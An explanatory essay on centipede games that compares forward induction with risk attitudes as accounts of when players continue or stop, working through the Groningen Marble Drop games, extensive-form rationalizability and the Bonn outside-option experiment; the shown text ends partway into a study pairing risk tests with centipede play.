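# Forward induction and risk attitudes in centipede games, and what they mean for testing AI agents

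## Centipede games and the two explanations

In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game and take a payoff or let it continue and pass the choice to the other player. If one player continues and the other stops on the next turn, the player who continued gets less than they would have got by stopping. But the largest payoffs usually come later, so if both players keep going, each can end up with more than if the first player had stopped immediately.

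Rosenthal (1981) introduced the game as his third example in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, without naming it. It was later named for its diagram, which has a long body of "continue" moves and a short leg wherever a player may stop. Game theorists took an interest because backward induction, the standard way of solving such a game, ends it at the first move, while people in centipede experiments usually continue well past that point. In Nagel and Tang's (1998) *Experimental Results on the Centipede Game in Normal Form*, players chose where to stop in a version with twelve stopping points, and did so a hundred times. Those in the first role picked the earliest point about 0.5% of the time.

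Two explanations of when people stop and when they continue concern how a player interprets the other player's behaviour. Forward induction means treating the other player's earlier moves as evidence. Someone who passed up a payoff was presumably pursuing a better one, which helps a player predict what they will do next. Risk attitudes are how a player weighs a sure payoff against a gamble. A player who lets the game continue gives up a sure payoff for one that depends on the other player's choice, and people differ in how willing they are to do that. Concern for the other player's payoff and limits on reasoning are rivals to both explanations.

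### A game with four moves

In *What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (Ghosh, Heifetz and colleagues, 2017), 50 students at the University of Groningen played a computer game called Marble Drop. A purple marble falls past a series of trapdoors, some controlled by the student and some by the computer, and lands in a bin of orange and blue marbles. The student gets the orange marbles and the computer gets the blue ones. At the end, the experimenters picked one game at random and paid the student €3.75 for each marble won in it.

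In their Game 1 the computer, C, moves first and the participant, P, second, and each has up to two turns. The points at which a player must choose are called decision nodes:

- At the first node C stops with *a* or continues with *b*.
- After *b*, P stops with *c* or continues with *d*.
- After *d*, C stops with *e* or continues with *f*.
- After *f*, P chooses between two endings, *g* and *h*.

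Ghosh, Verbrugge and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-cultural differences in playing centipede-like games with surprising opponents*, print the payoffs in full:

| The game ends with | Who chooses it | C gets | P gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | C | 4 | 1 |
| *c* | P | 1 | 2 |
| *e* | C | 3 | 1 |
| *g* | P | 1 | 4 |
| *h* | P | 6 | 3 |

At each of the first three nodes, the player who continues risks a lower payoff. C can get 4 by stopping at the start, but gets only 1 if C continues and P then stops. P can get 2 by stopping, but gets 1 if P continues and C then stops. At the third node, C can get 3 by stopping, but gets 1 if C continues and P plays *g*. Yet both players get more if the game ends at *h* than if C stops immediately.

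Game 1 is slightly unusual for a centipede game. In the textbook version, the pot grows each time a player passes, so a player who passes and gets the move back can stop for more than before. Here C can stop for 4 at its first node but for only 3 at its second. The game is a variant of one by the economist Philip Reny. The experimenters paired it with Game 2, which differs only in that C gets 2 for stopping at *a*, so waiting for the 3 at *e* is an improvement. Everything that can happen after C plays *b* is the same in both games.

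### Solving the game backwards

Backward induction works from the last node to the first, assuming that the player who moves at each node will choose the move that gives them the highest payoff from there.

If the players reason backward from the last node, each ends the game at every node where they move. At the last node, P chooses *g*, which gives 4, over *h*, which gives 3. At the node before, C therefore expects 1 from continuing and takes the 3 at *e*. At P's first node, P then expects only 1 from continuing and takes the 2 at *c*. At the start, C expects 1 from continuing and 4 from stopping, so C stops.

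A strategy in game theory is a full plan, with a choice for each node a player might face, including nodes that play never reaches. C's backward-induction strategy is *a;e* and P's is *c;g*. The outcome is 4 for C and 1 for P, although the players could have had 6 and 3. They don't reach that outcome because *g* gives P one marble more than *h* at the last node, and P has no way to commit to *h* in advance. If P could, C would do best to continue at C's second node (6 against 3), P would do best to continue before that (3 against 2), and C would do best to open the game with *b* (6 against 4).

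The reasoning is valid given the premise that everyone expects rational choice at every later node, whatever has happened before. This is a strong premise. P only gets to move if C has played *b*, but the backward induction solution has C play *a*. P has therefore just seen C depart from the solution, and must still predict C's next move as if nothing had happened. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, call this attitude "relentlessly reborn optimism".

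Rosenthal saw the problem too. In another of his examples, the second player gets to move only if the first has made a move that is not part of any equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing only their own. He asked whether the second player should ignore this evidence or allow for the possibility that the first player will keep acting against their own interest. He thought nothing sensible could be said about the second player's decision without information from outside the game.

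The continuation game is the part of a game that remains to be played from a given node. Games 1 and 2 have the same continuation game from P's first node onward, so a player who reasons backwards treats them alike and stops in both. But the games have different histories, since C has passed up 4 marbles in Game 1 and only 2 in Game 2. A player who uses forward induction considers that difference to work out which plan could have made *b* worth playing. The Groningen students had some reason to do this, because the experimenters had told them that in every game the computer would play the best reply to some plan it attributed to the student.

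### Treating the other player as a gamble

Rosenthal instead argued that a player should treat the other player's future moves like moves by chance, assigning a probability to each before deciding.

Rosenthal supported this with a simple game. Player 1 can take *x* dollars and end the game, or hand the choice to Player 2. Player 2 can then give both players nothing, or give Player 1 a million dollars and keep one dollar. A Player 2 who wants the dollar will choose the second option, so on the usual assumptions Player 1 should hand over the choice whenever *x* is less than a million. Rosenthal asked people what *x* would make them indifferent between taking the money and handing over the choice. They always named a figure below a million, even when he assured them that Player 2 was a very sensible person.

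Expected utility is the usual tool for such choices. A player's utility for an outcome is a number that measures how much the outcome is worth to that player. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a choice leads to *x* with probability *p* and to *y* otherwise, its expected utility is *p* · *u*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*y*). A player who maximises expected utility continues when the expected utility of continuing exceeds the utility of the sure payoff from stopping.

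Utility need not be proportional to money or marbles, so a player's choices also depend on their attitude to risk. A risk-averse player prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average payoff, a risk-seeking player prefers the gamble, and a risk-neutral player is indifferent between them. Suppose that Player 1 in Rosenthal's game thinks there is a 95% chance that Player 2 will choose sensibly. The gamble is then worth $950,000 on average, but a risk-averse Player 1 would accept a smaller sure sum instead. So a Player 1 who would settle for $700,000 may seriously doubt that Player 2 will choose sensibly, or may have few doubts but strongly dislike gambling with a fortune. We can't tell which from that sum alone, and the same problem arises in every centipede experiment.

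Small doubts about the other player can also build up over a long game. Rosenthal illustrated this by supposing that people choose the better of two options with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, capped at 1, where *D* is the difference in utility between the options, and that both players know this. At the last node of his centipede game, Player 2 does better to stop, and does so with probability 0.9. One node earlier, Player 1 compares 8 for stopping with an average of 7.3 for continuing. Stopping is better by a smaller margin, so its probability falls to 0.78. One node before that, Player 2 compares 9 with about 8.66 and stops with a probability of about 0.64. Further back, doubt about the next player's choice makes continuing the better option, and the players become certain to continue before the calculation reaches the first node.

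Game 1 is too short for this to happen. If we count marbles as units of utility, then under the formula P chooses *g* at the end with probability 0.9, so C expects 1.5 from continuing at the second node and gets 3 from stopping. The gap is wide enough that C is certain to stop under the formula, so P should stop too. A participant who continues in Game 1 in the hope of more marbles must therefore think C is more likely to play *f* than occasional slips alone would imply.

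### The order of payoffs and their size

Backward induction uses only the order of the payoffs. Solving Game 1 took four comparisons (4 over 3, 3 over 1, 2 over 1 and 4 over 1), and the solution would be the same if the larger number in each were ten times larger. None of the comparisons used C's payoff of 6 at *h*. Forward induction also relies on order, chiefly that the 4 C gave up is more than C's 3 at *e* but less than C's 6 at *h*.

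The size of the payoffs matters to a player who weighs gambles. If the experimenters raised C's payoff at *h* from 6 to 600, both kinds of induction would give the same answer as before, but anyone who thought of C as a gambler would expect C to continue. Game theorists call effects of order ordinal and effects of size cardinal. Ghosh and colleagues chose the payoffs for their 2017 experiment so that size would give as little guidance as possible. At even odds, P's gamble between 1 and 4 averages 2.5, against a sure 2, and C's gamble between 1 and 6 averages 3.5, against a sure 3. With margins that small, a mildly risk-averse player could either stop or continue.

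### How far a player looks into the other's mind

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and intend, and psychologists count its layers as orders. A P who uses zero-order theory of mind considers only the marbles, not C's view of the game: "There are 2 here and 4 further along, so I will go on." With first-order theory of mind, P also considers C's aims: "C wants blue marbles and will take the 3." With second-order theory of mind, P also considers what C believes about P: "C thinks that I will choose *g* at the end, so C will take the 3."

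Backward induction requires P to have that last thought, which leads P to stop. But a P who thinks "C gave up 4, so C must believe that I will choose *h*" is also reasoning at the second order, and will continue. Measuring how many layers a person uses therefore doesn't show which of these inferences the person makes. P can also weigh a gamble without thinking about C's mind, by guessing at the odds, though P might also attribute a risk attitude to C.

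### One choice, several reasons

Suppose now that C has played *b* and P is about to choose. Is P reading C's first move, or weighing a gamble?

P's choice alone does not show why P made it. Ghosh and colleagues (2019) point out that in Game 1, *c* fits both backward induction and a wish to avoid uncertainty, while *d* fits both forward induction and a taste for risk. P may stop after solving the game from the end, because a sure 2 feels better than a chance of getting 1, or because C looks like a cautious player who will take the 3. P may continue because C, having turned down 4, is unlikely to settle for 3, because 4 marbles seem worth the risk, or because C seems like a player who will go for 6.

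Forward induction and risk attitudes must each explain both continuing and stopping. Forward induction can explain stopping in Game 2, where a C who turned down 2 may well be planning to take the 3. In Game 1, however, it recommends *d*, so anyone who thinks people reason this way must explain why some of them stop. Risk attitudes can explain nearly any choice, because some combination of P's boldness and the boldness P attributes to C will fit it. That explanation is worth testing only if it predicts in advance which players will continue and in which games.

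The two explanations also overlap, because P may infer from C's first move, *b*, that C likes to gamble. Forward induction differs in that it uses the payoff C gave up. A P who reasons that way should care whether C turned down 4 marbles or 2, while a P who looks only at the gamble ahead has no reason to.

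## The case for forward induction

Supporters of forward induction think that a player who reasons backwards ignores information. Perea (2010), in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning*, describes such a player as taking the other player's past choices for granted and drawing no new conclusions from them.

According to Guarino's *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (2023), the game theorist Elon Kohlberg first set out the idea publicly in 1981. Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens later put it as a speech by a player who has just declined a safe payoff. The player says "I had the opportunity to get 2 for sure" and tells the other player to think well before deciding. The player doesn't have to say this aloud, because the other player has seen the move and knows what the first gave up.

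### Reny's objection to backward induction

Backward induction requires sequential rationality, which means that each player chooses optimally at every node, including nodes that the solution never reaches. In *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, Reny (1992) objected that sequential rationality is hard to justify at nodes that players can reach only by violating it.

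P's first node in Game 1 is one of these, since P moves only if C has departed from the solution. Reny proposed a weaker requirement, under which a strategy must be optimal only at nodes that it allows play to reach. He also suggested limits on what players may believe about someone who departs from the expected path. The mildest requires them to believe that this person is still maximising expected utility.

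Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, described a game in which all the players believe at the start that everyone is rational, that everyone believes this, and so on. Some courses of play would contradict this shared belief. If that happens, a player may have a rational reason to act against the backward-induction solution.

The belief breaks down in Game 1. If C expects P to choose *g* at the last node, C can get at most 3 after *b*, by ending the game at *e*, so a rational C would have taken the 4 instead. Once C has played *b*, then, P can no longer believe both that C is rational and that C expects P to be rational. The dispute between the two kinds of induction is largely about which of these beliefs P should give up. A P who reasons backwards expects C to be rational from now on and leaves *b* unexplained, whereas one who reasons forwards believes that C was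 rational all along and concludes that C must be wrong about P.

The game theorist Robert Aumann defended the backward solution on different grounds. In *On the Centipede Game* (1998), he proved that the first player in Rosenthal's game stops immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that everyone will choose rationally at the nodes play actually reaches. This is a good defence of C's first move, but it doesn't help P decide what to do after *b*, because under Aumann's assumption C never plays *b*.

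### Working out C's plan

C has two plans that begin with *b*. One is to continue and then stop at *e*, which gives C 3 marbles if P continues and 1 if P stops. No belief about P could make this plan sensible, because C could have had 4 marbles for certain.

The other plan is to continue twice, playing *b* and then *f*. It gives C 6 marbles if P plays *d* and then *h*, and 1 marble otherwise. If C thinks P will do this with probability *q*, the plan is worth 1 + 5*q* marbles on average, which is more than 4 when *q* is above 0.6. C therefore has a good reason to play *b* if C is fairly confident of reaching *h*, but not otherwise.

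So P should expect *f*. P's best reply is to continue with *d* and then take the 4 marbles at *g*. C expected *h* and will be disappointed, but P only needed to know what C was planning.

This inference fails in Game 2 because C turned down 2 marbles rather than 4. Continuing and then stopping at *e* gives C 3 if P continues, more than the 2 that C gave up. A risk-neutral C would choose this plan over stopping if C thought P was more likely than not to continue. C could reasonably choose either plan, so P can't tell from *b* alone which one C has in mind.

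P can still ask which plan rests on the more reasonable belief. To plan *f*, C must expect P to make the irrational choice of *h* over *g* at the end. To plan *e*, C need only expect P to continue in order to play *g*, which is sensible if P thinks C plans *f*. C's behaviour is therefore more rational if C plans *e*, so P should stop at *c*, as backward induction recommends.

### Extensive-form rationalizability

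The economist David Pearce turned this kind of reasoning into a general procedure in 1984, known as extensive-form rationalizability. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, restated it in a form that is easier to interpret. The procedure starts with every strategy each player has and removes some in each round. A strategy survives a round if the player could hold a set of beliefs, one for each of their nodes, that meets these conditions:

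- The strategy is the best choice at every node it allows the player to reach, given the belief held there.
- The player abandons a belief only when the other player's moves have contradicted it.
- At each node, the player believes that the other is using a strategy that survived the earlier rounds, if any of those strategies could have led there. If none could, the player goes back to the most recent round with survivors that could have.

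The procedure ends when a round removes nothing. For Games 1 and 2 it runs as follows, leaving out choices at nodes that a player's own plan rules out:

| Round | Game 1: C's plans removed | Game 1: P's plans removed | Game 2: C's plans removed | Game 2: P's plans removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *b* then *e* | *d* then *h* | none | *d* then *h* |
| 2 | *b* then *f* | *c* | *b* then *f* | none |
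| 3 | none | none | none | *d* then *g* |
| 4 | none | none | *b* then *e* | none |
| Plan left | *a* | *d* then *g* | *a* | *c* |

In Game 1, the first round removes C's plan to stop at *e*, because that plan always yields less than *a*. It also removes P's plan to finish with *h*, because *g* yields more. In the second round, P knows that C can only have reached P's node by planning *b* followed by *f*, so P rules out *c*. In the same round, C no longer expects *h* and drops the plan to play *f*.

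C now has no surviving plan that begins with *b*. If C plays *b* anyway, P can't explain it with the plans that survived the second round, so P goes back to the plans that survived the first. Of these, only *b* followed by *f* fits, so P still continues. This step is why P's answer differs from the backward solution.

### Strong belief in rationality

*Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) works out what players would have to believe for this procedure to describe their behaviour. Its central idea is strong belief. A player strongly believes a statement if they are certain of it at the start and at every later node that play could reach if the statement were true. They give it up only if the play contradicts it.

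Battigalli and Siniscalchi then define degrees of strategic sophistication. A player of the lowest degree is rational. At the next degree, a player is rational and strongly believes that the other player is rational. At the degree after that, a player starts by assuming that the other player holds this same strong belief. If a move rules this out, the player still assumes that the other is rational for as long as the evidence allows. They prove that each round of elimination corresponds to one more degree of sophistication.

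Before Game 1 begins, P assumes that C is rational and that C believes P is rational. When C plays *b*, P drops the assumption about what C believes but still assumes that C is rational. This follows what Battigalli called the best-rationalization principle, under which a player at each node credits the other with the highest degree of sophistication that still fits their moves.

The principle is one way to revise beliefs, and logic alone doesn't force P to adopt it. P could instead begin with a single hypothesis, that C is rational *and* expects P to play *g*. That hypothesis is false as soon as C plays *b*, and if P discards all of it, P can believe anything about C, including that C is irrational. To get to *f*, P must treat the two parts separately and give up the claim about C's expectations before the claim that C is rational. Battigalli and Siniscalchi acknowledge that the principle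 makes strong assumptions about belief revision, and they don't offer their theorem as an unqualified endorsement of extensive-form rationalizability.

P must also consider it possible that C expects *h*. Suppose everyone in a community assumed that nobody would ever expect a player to give up a marble at the last node. Then no rational C would play *b*, so P would learn from *b* only that C was irrational. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) works out what rationality and common strong belief in rationality imply under any such limits on what players might believe. Two people could both reason by forward induction and still respond to *b* differently because they disagree about what C could have believed.

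### Why both methods predict the same outcome

Forward and backward induction give P different strategies in Game 1, but both predict that C stops at *a*. Under forward induction, C stops because C expects P to respond to *b* by continuing and then taking *g*, which would leave C with 1 marble. Under backward induction, C instead expects P to stop at *c*.

Battigalli proved that this holds for every game of perfect information without relevant ties. A game has perfect information if the players move one at a time and see every earlier move. A tie is relevant if a player gets the same payoff from two endings and is the one who moves where the paths to them split. In Game 1, C gets 1 marble at both *c* and *g*, but P moves where the paths to them split, so this tie isn't relevant.

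Battigalli's proof relied on results about a different solution concept, and he remarked that he knew of no more intuitive proof. Heifetz and Perea (2015) later gave a direct proof in *On the outcome equivalence of backward induction and extensive form rationalizability*. It covers games like Game 1, where backward induction and extensive form rationalizability give different strategies but the same outcome.

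The theorem limits what forward induction can explain. People often continue at the start of a centipede game, but a player who followed extensive-form rationalizability throughout would stop there. Forward induction describes how P responds after C does something unexpected, so if both players follow the same one of these theories, an experimenter who records only where games end can't tell which it is. The responses also differ only for certain payoffs. Battigalli and Siniscalchi solved a standard four-move centipede, in which a player who waits can stop for more next time, and the two methods agreed on both the outcome and what the players should expect at each node.

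Forward and backward induction can give different outcomes when a game has relevant ties. Suppose that *h* gave P 4 marbles in Game 1, the same as *g*. P would be indifferent between them at the last node, so backward induction would have two solutions, and every move in the game would be part of one or the other. Under forward induction, C's plan to play *b* and then *e* would be as bad as before, so P would continue after *b*, and the game would never end at *c* or *e*. Ghosh and colleagues included a game of this kind, devised by Chen and Micali, in their experiment. They also cite the general result that, when there are ties, every forward induction outcome is also a backward induction outcome, but there may be fewer of them.

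With ties, the prediction also depends on how cautious the players are. *Common Reasoning About Admissibility* (Bicchieri and Schulte, 1996) gives an example in which Player 1 can stop at once, for payoffs of 2 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2. Otherwise Player 2 can stop for payoffs of 1 and 2, in the same order, or let Player 1 choose between 3 and 2 or 1 and 0. A sensible Player 1 would choose the 3, so Player 2 gets 2 either way, and backward induction allows the game to end immediately or run to the end. But if Player 2 allows for even a tiny chance that Player 1 will choose badly, Player 2 stops, because only stopping guarantees the 2. Expecting this, Player 1 ends the game at the first move to get 2 instead of 1.

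### Why C's attitude to risk doesn't matter

P can infer *f* in Game 1 without knowing anything about C's attitude to risk. Let *u* be C's utility for marbles, and assume only that C prefers more marbles to fewer. If C thinks P will continue with probability *r*, the expected utility of playing *b* and then *e* is

*r* · *u*(3) + (1 − *r*) · *u*(1).

This is an average of *u*(3) and *u*(1), so it can't be higher than *u*(3), which is lower than *u*(4). C therefore does better by stopping at *a*, whatever the value of *r* and whatever the shape of *u*. This holds even if C loves gambling, because the gamble's best prize is smaller than the sure payoff.

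C's attitude to risk does affect how confident C must be of reaching *h* before *b* is worthwhile. The probability has to exceed

(*u*(4) − *u*(1)) / (*u*(6) − *u*(1)).

This is 0.6 for a risk-neutral C, about 0.69 for a risk-averse C whose utility is the square root of the number of marbles, and about 0.43 for a risk-seeking C whose utility is the square of that number. But all three would follow *b* with *f*, which is what P wants to know. Once P is sure of *f*, P's own attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because P is choosing between a certain 4 and a certain 2.

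Battigalli showed that in all centipede-like games without relevant ties, too, the players don't need to know each other's risk attitudes at any step of the elimination. This isn't true of every game of perfect information. Faruk Gul and Reny found a three-player game in which, after one round of elimination, a player's option to leave is worse than tossing a coin between two other moves, although neither move is always better than leaving. Comparing leaving with the coin toss requires averaging utilities, so the result can depend on the player's attitude to risk.

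The case for forward induction is stronger because P needs to know so little. Bonanno (2014) observes in *A doxastic behavioral characterization of generalized backward induction* that assuming players know how their opponents rank the outcomes is already demanding, and assuming they know their opponents' attitudes to risk is even more so. In Marble Drop, the ranking is easy to see if each side simply wants more marbles of its own colour.

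Guarino built a version of forward induction for games in which the players know only each other's rankings of the outcomes. A strategy counts as rational if it maximises expected utility for some beliefs and some utility function that agrees with the player's ranking. Guarino removes the other strategies round by round and shows that, in perfect-information games without relevant ties, only the backward induction outcome remains. Game theorists had expected this, but nobody had proved it for games defined by rankings alone.

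Guarino suggests that experimenters could use the method to check whether people's choices fit forward induction without first measuring their risk attitudes. He also warns that an attitude measured with lotteries may not carry over to a game against another person. Still, a choice can fit forward induction without the player having reasoned that way, as with P's choice of *d* in Game 1.

### Experiments with outside options

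Most experiments on forward induction use games other than centipedes. Typically, one player first chooses between a sure payoff (the outside option) and entering a second stage, where both players choose at the same time. In a standard example, Player 1 can take 2 or enter. In the second stage, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 1 if both choose Player 1's preferred outcome. These payoffs are reversed if both choose Player 2's preferred outcome, and both players get nothing if their choices don't match. A Player 1 who enters has turned down 2 and must be hoping for 3, so Player 2 should choose Player 1's preferred outcome.

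Balkenborg and Nagel (2015), in *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, review earlier experiments and find that many support forward induction, while others suggest different reasons for the same behaviour. One experiment produced the forward induction result, but also produced it in a game where forward induction makes no prediction. In another, forward induction predicted well only when it coincided with a simple dominance argument, meaning that one option was better than another whatever the other player did. Presentation also matters, since in some studies forward induction predicted behaviour well when people moved in sequence but poorly when they saw the same game as a table of strategies.

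Balkenborg and Nagel's own results strongly contradicted forward induction. Their experiment ran in Bonn in 1989 and 1990 with 154 students, who played 50 rounds in fixed roles with randomly changing partners. In about half of the plays, chosen at random, Player 1 could first take an outside option that paid 7 to Player 1 and 4 to Player 2. If Player 1 declined the option or did not have it, the pair went on to a second stage, where they had to agree on a division of 12 points. If both proposed the unequal division, Player 1 got 9 and Player 2 got 3. If both proposed the equal division, each got 6. If their proposals differed, both got nothing.

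A Player 1 who turns down 7 can't sensibly be aiming for 6. Player 2 should therefore expect the unequal proposal and agree to it, since 3 points are better than none. Player 1 should foresee this, enter, and get 9.

That happened in fewer than 2% of the plays with an outside option. Player 1 took the option in 88% of them. When there was no outside option, 86% of plays ended in the equal division. The proposals in the second stage show more of what the students were thinking:

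| Share proposing the unequal division | No outside option | After Player 1 turned down 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 | 11% | 57% |
| Player 2 | 4% | 18% |

Both shares rose after Player 1 turned down 7, as forward induction predicts. However, the rise among Player 2s was small, and it wasn't statistically significant in the first eight sessions alone. The comparison also rests on only about 225 plays in which Player 1 entered.

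The other 43% of entrants are a bigger problem for the theory, because they gave up a sure 7 and then proposed a division that could give them at most 6. If we pool the sessions, a Player 2 who answered with the unequal proposal would have earned about 1.7 points on average (57% of 3), against about 2.6 for the equal proposal (43% of 6). The students in Player 2's role were therefore mostly right not to draw the inference, since entrants often didn't behave as it assumes.

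Some entrants may have wanted a fair division enough to accept a lower payoff for it. Others were probably still learning, since the students didn't see the payoffs until play began. In the first round, half of all plays ended in something other than the outside option (or the equal division, in games with no outside option). After the fifteenth round, that share was never above 13.5%.

These results don't carry over directly to Game 1. In Bonn, a Player 2 who followed the inference had to accept 3 points while the other player took 9, even though an obvious fair division was available. In Game 1, P gets the largest payoff available to P by following the inference. If people refuse to act on forward induction mainly when it means giving in to an unfair demand, P should be more willing to act on it than the Bonn students were.

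### Could the surprising move be a mistake?

C may have played *b* by accident, or without understanding the game. In that case *b* is not evidence of C's plan, and C may well take the 3 at *e*. This is also a natural defence of backward induction, because if departures from the solution are accidental, one at this node is no reason to expect another at the next, and P can safely ignore it.

Supporters of forward induction reply that P shouldn't assume C made a mistake when C could have had a good reason for the move. For Battigalli, a minimal hypothesis of rationality is that the other player avoids strategies that are worse whatever happens. In Game 1, though, C has a good reason to play *b* only if C is wrong about what P will do at the end. P is therefore comparing two kinds of error, an accidental move and a misjudgment, and which is more likely depends on who is playing.

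C might also be pretending to be irrational to mislead P, a possibility Battigalli raises for another game. In Game 1, if C fooled P into continuing and then stopped at *e*, C would get 3 marbles, less than the 4 C had turned down. In Game 2 the same trick would earn C an extra marble, so P has another reason to be warier there.

The Groningen experimenters told the students that the computer always played the best reply to some plan it attributed to them, which left little room for mistakes. In Game 1, no plan of the student's makes *b* followed by *e* a best reply. A student who believed the instructions could therefore deduce that *f* would follow *b*, without trusting that the opponent was rational.

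P can't be as sure about a human opponent, but continuing can still be the better choice. Suppose that C will play *f* if *b* was deliberate and stop at *e* if *b* was a slip. If *p* is the probability that *b* was deliberate, continuing gives P an average of 4*p* + (1 − *p*) marbles, while stopping gives 2. A risk-neutral P should therefore continue if *p* is above one third, which means that slips are less than twice as common as deliberate moves. In Bonn, 57% of the entrants made the proposal that fits a deliberate plan. If the same share applied in Game 1, P would average about 2.7 marbles by continuing.

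But if P thinks this way, continuing is a gamble, so P's own attitude to risk matters again. For instance, if P's utility is the square root of the number of marbles, P should continue only if *p* is above 0.41.

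## The case for risk attitudes

A P who reasons by forward induction is sure that *f* comes next, but most people who see a stranger make an odd move would be less sure. If risk attitudes explain P's choice instead, P doesn't need to work out why C played *b*. P just guesses the odds and picks whichever seems better, a sure 2 marbles or a gamble that yields 4 or 1.

This view requires much less of P than forward induction does. P needs only a rough guess about C's next move and some sense of how much risk is acceptable. People differ in both, so the view also explains why they make different choices in the same game. It can also be tested, because it predicts that P will make the same choice in Games 1 and 2 after *b*.

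### How sure P has to be

Economists often describe a person's attitude to risk with one number, *r*, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The utility of *x* marbles is then

*x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

or log *x* if *r* is 1. A risk-neutral player has an *r* of 0, a risk-averse player has a positive *r*, and a risk-seeking player has a negative one. With this kind of utility, multiplying every payoff by the same number changes none of a player's choices, so it doesn't matter whether we count marbles or euros.

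Let *p* be the probability P gives to *f*. If P continues, P gets 4 marbles with probability *p*, by playing *g* at the end, and 1 marble otherwise. P should continue if

*p* · *u*(4) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(1) > *u*(2),

which means that *p* must exceed (*u*(2) − *u*(1)) / (*u*(4) − *u*(1)). When we put in the utilities, the factor 1/(1 − *r*) cancels and leaves

(2^(1 − *r*) − 1) / (4^(1 − *r*) − 1).

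Since 4^(1 − *r*) is the square of 2^(1 − *r*), the denominator is (2^(1 − *r*) − 1) times (2^(1 − *r*) + 1). The first of these cancels too, so the threshold is

*p*\* = 1 / (1 + 2^(1 − *r*)).

For a risk-neutral P, this gives the same threshold as before, one third. The threshold rises to one half at *r* = 1 (log 2 is half of log 4) and two thirds at *r* = 2.

A single choice doesn't reveal P's belief or attitude to risk. It shows only whether *p*, the chance P gives *f*, is above or below *p*\*, which depends on *r*. If P stops, P could be risk-neutral with a *p* of 30%, or have an *r* of 2 and a *p* of 60%. If P continues, P could be risk-neutral with a *p* of 40%, or have an *r* of 1 and a *p* of 55%.

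### How much risk P expects C to take

P's own attitude to risk determines how likely *f* must be before P continues. The attitude P attributes to C affects how likely P thinks *f* is. The two attitudes can have opposite effects on whether P continues.

Ghosh and colleagues consider a P who thinks C is confused, because C has just departed from the backward-induction solution. Such a P might suppose that C sees *g* and *h* as equally likely at the last node. At the node before, C then has a choice between a sure 3 and an even gamble on 1 or 6. For *r* below 1, C prefers the gamble if

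(1 + 6^(1 − *r*)) / 2 > 3^(1 − *r*).

The two sides are equal when C's *r* is about 0.48. So P should expect *f* if P attributes an *r* of 0.4 to C, and *e* if P attributes an *r* of 0.6.

The same calculation gives the chance of *h* that C needs at other levels of risk aversion:

| The player's own *r* | Chance of *f* that P needs to continue | Chance of *h* that C needs to play *f* |
| --- | --- | --- |
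| −0.5 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A bold P may therefore stop, and a cautious P may continue. Suppose P is bold, with an *r* of −0.5, but is 80% sure that C is too cautious to play *f*. P then puts the chance of *f* at 20%, which is less than the 26% P needs, so P should stop. A cautious P with an *r* of 2 should continue if P is 90% sure that C is bold enough to play *f*.

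But C's boldness alone isn't enough to make *f* likely. C gains from *f* only if P then plays *h*, which loses P a marble. Even with an *r* of −0.5, C needs a 31% chance that P will play *h*. So P must also believe that C is quite unsure about P's last move. Forward induction has a similar weakness, because there *b* also makes sense only if C is wrong about what P will do.

P could also use *b* to judge C's attitude to risk. Suppose P thinks that C gave the game an even chance of ending at *h*, and otherwise expected 1 marble. In Game 1, C would give up 4 marbles for that gamble only if C's *r* were below about −0.56, which is very risk-seeking. In Game 2, C would give up 2 marbles for it at any *r* below about 1.5. So *b* suggests that C is risk-seeking in Game 1, but P can infer very little from it about C in Game 2. This reasoning gives P more reason to continue in Game 1, which forward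 induction also recommends. But it requires P to interpret C's past move, so the simple version of the risk view no longer applies.

### When risk attitudes change what is rational

In some games, attitudes to risk determine whether a rational player could ever choose a particular strategy. Suppose Player 2 goes left or right, and Player 1 can bet on left, bet on right, or take a sure 4. A winning bet pays 10 and a losing bet pays nothing.

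Whatever Player 1 believes, one of the two bets has at least an even chance of winning, so it is worth at least 5 on average. A risk-neutral Player 1 therefore never has a reason to take the 4. But if Player 1 thinks Player 2 is equally likely to go either way, and has an *r* above about 0.24, the sure 4 is better than either bet. Player 2 must then allow for the possibility that Player 1 takes the 4. This can make more of Player 2's choices rational, and Player 1 must allow for those in turn.

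Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, proved a general result of this kind for games in which players choose whole strategies at once. He kept each player's ranking of the outcomes fixed and changed only their attitudes to risk. A strategy is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about the other players' remaining strategies. The set of rationalizable strategies can grow but never shrink as players become more risk-averse, and it can shrink but never grow as they become more risk-seeking. It reaches an upper limit under extreme risk aversion and a lower limit under extreme risk-seeking.

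In Game 1, unlike in the betting example, attitudes to risk change only how confident a player must be. As before, no attitude to risk can justify C's plan to play *b* and then *e*. For P, *c* and the plan to play *d* and then *g* are each the best choice under some belief, at any *r*. In games with more options, attitudes to risk can also change which moves the other player should consider possible.

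### Centipede players who also took risk tests

If attitudes to risk drive these choices, people who avoid risk elsewhere should stop earlier in centipede games. This is because, as Crosetto and Mantovani (2018) explain in *Representation effects in the centipede game*, if two players see the same chance of their opponent stopping next, the more risk-averse one should be quicker to stop.

The usual test of risk attitude is a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The riskier one gets better further down the list, so people who switch to it later are more risk-averse. Li, Lin and colleagues (2021) gave a test of this type to students at summer camps run by Xiamen University, in *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*. In total, 1,218 students took part in at least some of the experiment, which included three rounds of a four-node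 centipede game.

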